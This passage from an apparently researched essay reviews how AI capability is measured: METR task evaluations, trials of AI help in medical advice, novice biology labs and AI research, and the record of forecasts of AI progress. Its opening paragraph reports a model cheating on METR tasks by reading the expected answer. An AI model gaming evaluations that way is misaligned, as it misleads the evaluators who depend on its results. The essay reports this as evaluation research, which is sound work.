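METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is fair if the question is whether Sol did the task as instructed. But a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task properly, so this method may underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success almost certainly overestimates its ability, since reading the expected answer takes much less skill than two weeks of programming. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so another tester could get a different estimate from the same model.

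METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those benchmark scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response.

### Medical advice with a person in between

Even a sound score may be a poor guide to the results people will get. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of people who had fallen ill at home. For each case, participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while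 a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

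Bean and colleagues read the conversations to see where the correct answers had been lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out something important. A doctor would normally ask about the missing symptoms, so this was partly a failure of the models too. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a dangerous bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

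More of the correct answers were lost between the conversation and the participant's final choice. This wasn't only due to weak human use, because the models made the choice difficult. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. They were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions, much like the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

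The models' own ability was a larger part of the problem in choosing what to do. Even with the full descriptions, they chose correctly only 56.3% of the time. Perfect communication would have helped participants much more in naming conditions than in deciding whether to call an ambulance.

The researchers tried to predict the participants' results from exam questions on the same medical conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with language models simulating patients didn't help much either, because the simulated patients did better than real people and their results matched the real ones only weakly.

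These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The result also depends on who is using the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without. Medical students know what information a diagnosis needs and can recognise an unlikely suggestion. The cases and tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to training, but the trial shows that an assistant can help one group a lot even if it does little for another.

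### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Language models also do well on written tests about laboratory work, outscoring experts on some. This has raised concern that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models helped in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

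The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) had expected 27% with AI and 12% without, but the benefit they predicted didn't appear in the main result.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it) and tended to get further through the other tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the results after the trial, they estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible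 range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

Some of the difficulty came from the models. In a task on joining pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but asked for the right ones about as often.

The beginners may also have missed available help. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to a model, and they may not have known which questions to ask. But people who used the models more weren't more successful at growing cells, so encouraging more use probably wouldn't have solved the problem. Much of the work also depends on handling equipment and recognising healthy cells by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that even a correct text answer can fail to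 teach a manual skill.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a clearer benefit when beginners worked entirely on computers. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, but their results are consistent with the physical work limiting the benefit in the laboratory.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In the METR trial, by contrast, months of use hardly changed the programmers' estimates. A possible reason is that a failed laboratory task is obvious, whereas a programmer who finishes a job can't see how long it would have taken without AI.

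### Research that needed more than engineering

In the most recent of these studies, the results did not depend on an inexperienced user. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for a leading conference.

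The agents could do all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the technical faults they met, including repeated crashes on four rented machines. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one at 2 out of 6 and the other at 1.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled what the human researchers had tried. But the agents tested them only on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the results were disappointing. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, failed, and wrote a paper concluding that nothing of that kind would work. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

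The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review system never recommended accepting a paper. The agents responded mainly by adding qualifications, even though both had spent less than half of their $3,000, so a larger budget would probably not have saved these papers.

This looks more like weak ability than people using the AI poorly, but the setup could be partly to blame. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. They also had only six days, while the original authors had spent months. To check whether the harness was responsible, Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. It found better data than Opus had, but it also ran experiments that were too small and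 made no original contribution. It planned poorly too, though in a different way, spending its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are too few to show how agents would do in AI research generally. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, as they acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

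Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors what they expected. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. The co-authors were much too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

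## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

Those twelve co-authors guessed about a single experiment. Since 2021, several organisers have asked larger groups to make numerical forecasts of AI progress, then checked them after the deadline.

### The 2021 contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, ran an early contest of this kind. His research group had released MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best model scored 6.9%. In August and September 2021, people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best scores that any system would reach on MATH and three other benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. They assigned probabilities to the possible scores. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

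A year later, Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, but this happened about three years earlier. They overestimated progress only on the altered pictures.

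The error on MATH was so large only because Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the forecast for the following year was far too low regardless of that timing. The forecasters had predicted 21% for June 2023, and the actual score was 69.6%.

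The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's website also limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected group called Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and it gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years later. Eli Lifland, who had posted his own predictions, called his MATH forecast "quite poor" and thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

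Steinhardt hadn't expected such fast progress either. He suspects that most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, but he bases this on conversations because the researchers hadn't recorded any predictions. He then published his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. These are good forecasts, though two questions are a very small sample.

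The MATH result also depended on the test conditions. Soon after the deadline, a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% when it could run code. The organisers had ruled out calculators, so that score wouldn't have counted.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger competition in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved others' forecasts. Participants made their final changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

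By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
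| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes in the table were not independent, because better language models improved results on all of them. The four misses therefore reflect a single failure to anticipate how fast language models would improve. Treating the outcomes as independent would overstate the error, since it would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen by the superforecasters' numbers, and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

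Some superforecasters may not have known how good the models already were. In his 2023 review, Steinhardt notes that during the first stage they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva had already reached 50% around that time. They raised their forecasts in later stages, so they had probably not heard about Minerva's result at first. The experts may have done better in the first stage simply because they had heard about it.

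The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions in the tournament. Both did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups also expected too much of some other technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

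The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules. One predicted no change, and the other continued the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule over the 38 questions. These questions covered all the subjects in the tournament, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH scores. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

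### A panel that forecasts every month

The institute started a more regular survey in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years. The experts in its first surveys included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, who generally predict slower progress than the experts. Every month, panellists give probabilities and explain their reasons, and the institute repeats some questions to see whether opinions have changed.

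In November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

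But a reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. A score of 14% is about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The top four models before it had each solved one, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI systems could collectively solve. Luck also matters a lot with so few problems, and a model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low under the survey's rules, which count the highest score, but this result alone can't show how much they underestimated the models.

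In a later LEAP survey, respondents predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

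The experts' median forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. After the Mythos result, it would need to grow only another 10% in almost eight months to reach 3.4 hours. This suggests the forecasts were too low, although the question covers the whole year and a single new model can account for most of a year's growth.

In 2025, the panel's median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. An expert who assumed the same chance each year would have put it at about 6%, so a solution this early would be a surprise. But it wouldn't show that the 60% forecast was wrong, because the forecast covered any date up to 2040.

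Forecasters have also predicted AI's progress at forecasting itself, which ForecastBench measures by comparing AI systems' predictions with those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a February summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which says that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment disputes how the institute presented the result and thinks that the full report gives a different impression. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* was arguing that AI had probably caught up, though parity would not settle a forecast that AI would beat the benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews competitions on the forecasting website Metaculus, still puts professional forecasters ahead of AI systems.

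LEAP's broader questions are harder to score. In one, panellists estimated the chance that each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) would be the best match for reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported their answers as the chance of each scenario happening. But an outcome can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the others without including everything in it, such as AI systems that write prize-winning novels. The institute agreed to correct the error after a reader noticed it.

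### Opposite mistakes about biology

Two of the Forecasting Research Institute's studies looked at whether language models could help people make biological weapons. For the first, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about problems in laboratory experiments. Most thought this would happen after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, months after the survey.

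This mistake affected the experts' estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached this level on the test. An expert who thought AI was years from reaching it would have used the lower number for the present, even though her own reasoning now supported the higher one.

The second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, looked more closely at the forecasts for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, where forecasters had expected too much of AI. It reports the forecasts of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median superforecaster expected 8% of beginners to complete the main tasks with only the internet and 16% with AI as well. The median virologist expected 30% and 40%. In the trial, 6.6%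 completed them with only the internet and 5.2% with AI as well.

Virologists were the least accurate group, mostly because they overestimated beginners. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, whereas superforecasters expected it to double. Virologists may know their field too well to imagine how a beginner might fail, which would be a misjudgement of beginners rather than of AI. The groups were small, so the differences between them could also be due to chance.

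Together, the two studies show that people can underestimate how well a model answers questions about laboratory work and overestimate how much those answers help someone do the work. The studies' participants weren't all the same people, but one person could easily make both mistakes. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, the forecasters expected a 7% success rate with AI if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. No one has run that repeat, so the forecast can't be checked.

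### When forecasters expected fast progress

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey for 2025 that drew a different group of people. Most of the 421 participants came through the site's newsletter and social media posts. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

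Epoch AI, which analysed the survey with its organisers, compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the best scores reached:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
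| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores the code a model starts with as 0 and the level of a human expert as 1, so a model that does better than that level scores above 1. Some forecasters answered before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and others answered afterwards, when they could see its scores.

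These forecasts were much better than those from the 2022 tournament. The participants expected very large improvements on all five benchmarks, and these mostly happened. Epoch AI named Cybench as the one exception, but it wrote this before the OSWorld result was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%. The corrected result means the OSWorld forecast was 12.6 points too low. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average error was about 10 points, and only the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

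The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3, who made up roughly a third of participants, and about 10% too high among those who answered later. These errors cancelled out when the organisers combined the groups. The score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which often gives lower scores. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%.

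The other close forecast was a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench. The final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, which would have made the forecast too low.

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 76.5% of the ranges for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench, and about 87% for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. This is fairly good calibration, although only about a third of those who answered a question gave a usable range. All the ranges for a benchmark are also checked against the same result, so they aren't independent tests.

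The AI Digest survey and the 2022 tournament do not establish that AI enthusiasts are better forecasters than superforecasters. The survey asked about one year ahead, while the tournament asked about two or three. By 2025, the survey's respondents had also seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several years of rapidly rising scores. A fair comparison would need both groups to answer the same questions at the same time.

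AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, opened a survey for 2026 in January and closed it on the 25th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmark scores, company revenue, public opinion and the effect of AI on productivity among its subjects. There are no results yet because the questions cover all of 2026.

### Revenue, public concern and risk

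The AI Digest participants did worse on the practical effects of AI. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Some participants may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead, but Epoch AI read their explanations and doubts that many did.

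Part of the error came from an old number. The survey gave the current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies were making about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the number in the survey. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given

6.4 × (16 / 4.7) ≈ $21.8 billion

The old number therefore accounts for less than half of the $14.4 billion shortfall. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, when many participants had expected it to double or triple.

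But the participants overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6% did, only slightly more than in 2024. Some had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention.

The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts with such weapons. But they were predicting a company's assessment of its models, not the outcome of a trial like Hong and colleagues', so a forecaster who was right about how little the models would help could still have lost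 points when OpenAI changed its rating.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within about three years. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

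The results behind that average varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Company valuations were predicted to reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI's did so in October. Estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research were well behind the scenario, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

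The overall number depends on how the group combined these results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the average speed is 75% and the median 84%. The group prefers to average within each category first, because it considers computing power a less useful sign of how close the scenario is. This is reasonable, but a critic with different priorities could use the same data to make AI 2027 look noticeably better or worse.

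The forecast for time horizons also has two scores, because the group's original graph didn't match its forecasting model. Time horizons measured at an 80% success rate grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical path from the model. But an error in the graph made the predicted growth too fast, and actual growth was only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. Anyone who relied on the graph would have overestimated progress, even though the model was about right.

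The AI 2027 scenario wasn't exactly a forecast either. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for AI fully taking over programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

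The grades are from early 2026 and may already be too low. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who seems to have worked on the grading writes that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario's prediction. The group graded its own predictions, but it published them and the results so that others could check.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

Old information caused errors in several of these records. Superforecasters overlooked Minerva in 2022, and the AI Digest survey gave an old revenue figure. Some of the survey's participants also started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified when o3 had already reached 71.7%. That lower starting point should have made their forecasts too low, yet the median forecast was too high. Checking the latest scores first would help, but it isn't enough to prevent errors.

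Some people knew the current score but ignored how fast it was rising. Epoch AI found that participants who explained their Cybench forecasts often described how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies wouldn't want to publish high scores for hacking, because they might bring more scrutiny. A task's difficulty for people can't show how much a model will improve in a year, although participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments were also tempted to use it as a guide.

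Continuing a trend isn't straightforward either, because scores can't rise above 100%. They often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. One simple version assumes that the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each year:

odds = score / (100% − score)

If the odds triple each year, a model that starts at 10% will score 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in the next four years. A forecaster who just repeats the last year's gain in points will be too low at first and too high later:

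| Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 90% |

Progress was equally steady in all these years. Whether a forecaster guesses too low or too high depends on where the benchmark is on the curve, so the same habit may lead them to underestimate progress on a new benchmark and overestimate it on an old one.

A forecaster can know about the curve without knowing how steep it will be. In 2025, the odds on Cybench rose more than eightfold, while those on SWE-bench Verified rose by only about 70% from o3's score. Some AI Digest participants predicted high scores on SWE-bench Verified because they thought it was on the steep part of its curve. The benchmark's faulty tests may have kept scores below their predictions. Epoch AI had doubted this explanation, partly because 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model, but OpenAI's later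 audit makes it more plausible.

Forecasters can underestimate progress before a sudden jump in scores and overestimate it afterwards. Before o3, FrontierMath seemed almost out of reach. After o3, one forecaster, writing for Epoch AI, expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable. He later thought he had read too much into o3's jump. He had also assumed that models would solve most of the graduate-level problems, but the benchmark's difficulty levels didn't match how hard the problems were for models.

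A benchmark may change before a forecast's deadline. The organisers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, which can also change. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found a similar difficulty with METR's time horizons. Among the seven models with results on both versions of METR's tasks, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, although with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 2.6. A forecaster who predicts one more doubling therefore needs to say which version she means.

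Costa also collected 71 measurements of AI progress, 52 of them from METR. If METR's tasks favour one kind of ability, a forecast that relies on them will have the same bias, and adding more of METR's results won't correct it. His collection was only a sample, so the exact share means little, but many forecasts do depend on the same few sources.

The choice of questions can make forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. Organisers usually ask about the best score of any system, which can only stay the same or rise. When the Hypermind forecasters predicted 12.7% for MATH, the best score was already 6.9%, so they could have been at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. New benchmarks also attract interest because current models do badly on them, and popular ones give developers a reason to train for those tasks. Both make fast progress more likely on benchmarks than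 on a random piece of work. We therefore can't tell from forecasters' record on benchmarks whether people underestimate AI's progress at, say, organising an office move.

### From next year's scores to the distant future

The AI Digest participants were roughly right about last year's benchmarks, but this gives little reason to trust their long-term predictions. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030, and the AI Futures Project observes that their benchmark accuracy would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date. However, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

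People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree in part about how well benchmark scores reflect progress towards it. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

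Many bold predictions are too vague to check this way. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews public statements, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" in 2025. The review marks it as mostly false but adds that jagged capabilities make it hard to judge. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which was specific enough for the review to mark simply as false.

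Forecasts of AGI differ widely even when the term is carefully defined. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. AI Digest's definition seems to include physical work too, which should make it harder to meet, yet the median date from AI Digest's participants was 20 years earlier.

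The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

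## Do experts judge present systems better than the public?

Anyone can check a judgement about a present AI system immediately, whereas it may take decades to learn which forecasts about AGI were right. Researchers have mostly tested the public's judgements and have seldom tested experts on the same questions.

### Estimates checked against results

Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people in the United States across their main experiments. Participants who saw exam questions overestimated how often GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered them correctly. After each estimate, these participants also answered the question themselves while able to see the model's answer. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Disagreeing with the model therefore slightly lowered their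 accuracy, probably because most of them knew little about the subjects.

In an experiment described in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), each participant estimated the score of another player, either a real person or an AI agent, in quizzes on art, video games, cities and mathematics. The researchers chose agents that were about as accurate as people (89.6% and 90.0% in one mathematics quiz, for example). In a review of this research, Seymour and colleagues report that participants tended to overestimate the agents compared with themselves.

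Both results are overestimates, but Dreyfuss and Raux found that people's average estimate of ChatGPT's mathematics was almost exactly right. The three studies also used models that are now old, so they can't show whether the public overrates the systems of 2026.

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which players predict how well GPT-4 will do on various questions. Carlini suspected that most people who make confident claims about language models don't know what current ones can do. He now warns players that the questions are about GPT-4 as it was at launch, so a high score only shows that someone understands a model from 2023.

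The answer key to a quiz about AI can also go out of date. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports on a 20-question quiz with a pass mark of 12. About half the respondents knew that AI could beat top chess players, but 79% were marked wrong for saying that AI could write basic programs by itself. They may have overrated the systems of the time, but the same answer would be correct today. Someone who learned the official answer and never checked it again would now underrate AI.

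### What opinion polls measure

Many surveys that compare experts with the public are about hopes and fears, not ability. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* discusses one example from Stanford's AI Index, in which 73% of AI experts but 23% of American adults expected AI to be good for jobs. The numbers come from a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, which counted people as experts if their work related to AI and they had written for or presented at an AI conference. The article jokes that such people would naturally like AI. A more basic problem is that someone may expect AI to be bad for jobs because she thinks it is very capable.

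People can dislike AI without thinking it is weak, but executives sometimes treat that dislike as a failure to notice what AI can do. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who wrote that it "cracks me up when I hear people call AI underwhelming". The same article cites a poll in which 70% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, a complaint they would be unlikely to make about a technology they considered weak.

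Some polls cover present ability. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* surveyed 1,110 American adults in July 2026 on whether AI could think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. On factual questions, 44% thought AI was better than humans and 18% thought it was worse. The result was closer for complex reasoning (33% to 28%), and most of those who chose a side thought humans were better at creative questions.

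This is a reasonable profile of AI's abilities, but the poll didn't compare it with any test results. The poll also measured what Americans think of each other. AI led the average person by only 4 points, but led Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, because members of each party rated the other party's thinking so low.

### How much more progress do experts expect?

The LEAP panel allows a more careful comparison, although its questions are mostly about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median forecasts showed less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons, more progress in 21%, and no clear difference in 9%.

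These gaps are fairly small compared with the disagreement within each group. The panel's full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), compared randomly chosen experts with randomly chosen members of the public. The expert was 16 percentage points more likely to be the one predicting faster progress. If there were no ties, the expert would predict faster progress in about 58 of every 100 pairs, and the member of the public in the other 42.

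The public sometimes expected more of AI than the experts did. On average, the public gave the "rapid" scenario for 2030 a 26% chance, and the experts gave it 23%. Someone with no opinion might give each of the three scenarios about 33%, so the public's higher number could partly reflect uncertainty. The public also expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027, while the experts expected 1.6%. For 2040, the public forecast 15% and the experts 25%. On this question, the public may have overrated what AI can do now and underrated how fast it will improve, or may just have found small percentages hard to estimate.

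Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers could explain the public's slower forecasts. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress. But most of the public sample had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weighted their answers to match the US population, but weighting by characteristics such as age can't remove every difference between engaged participants and other people.

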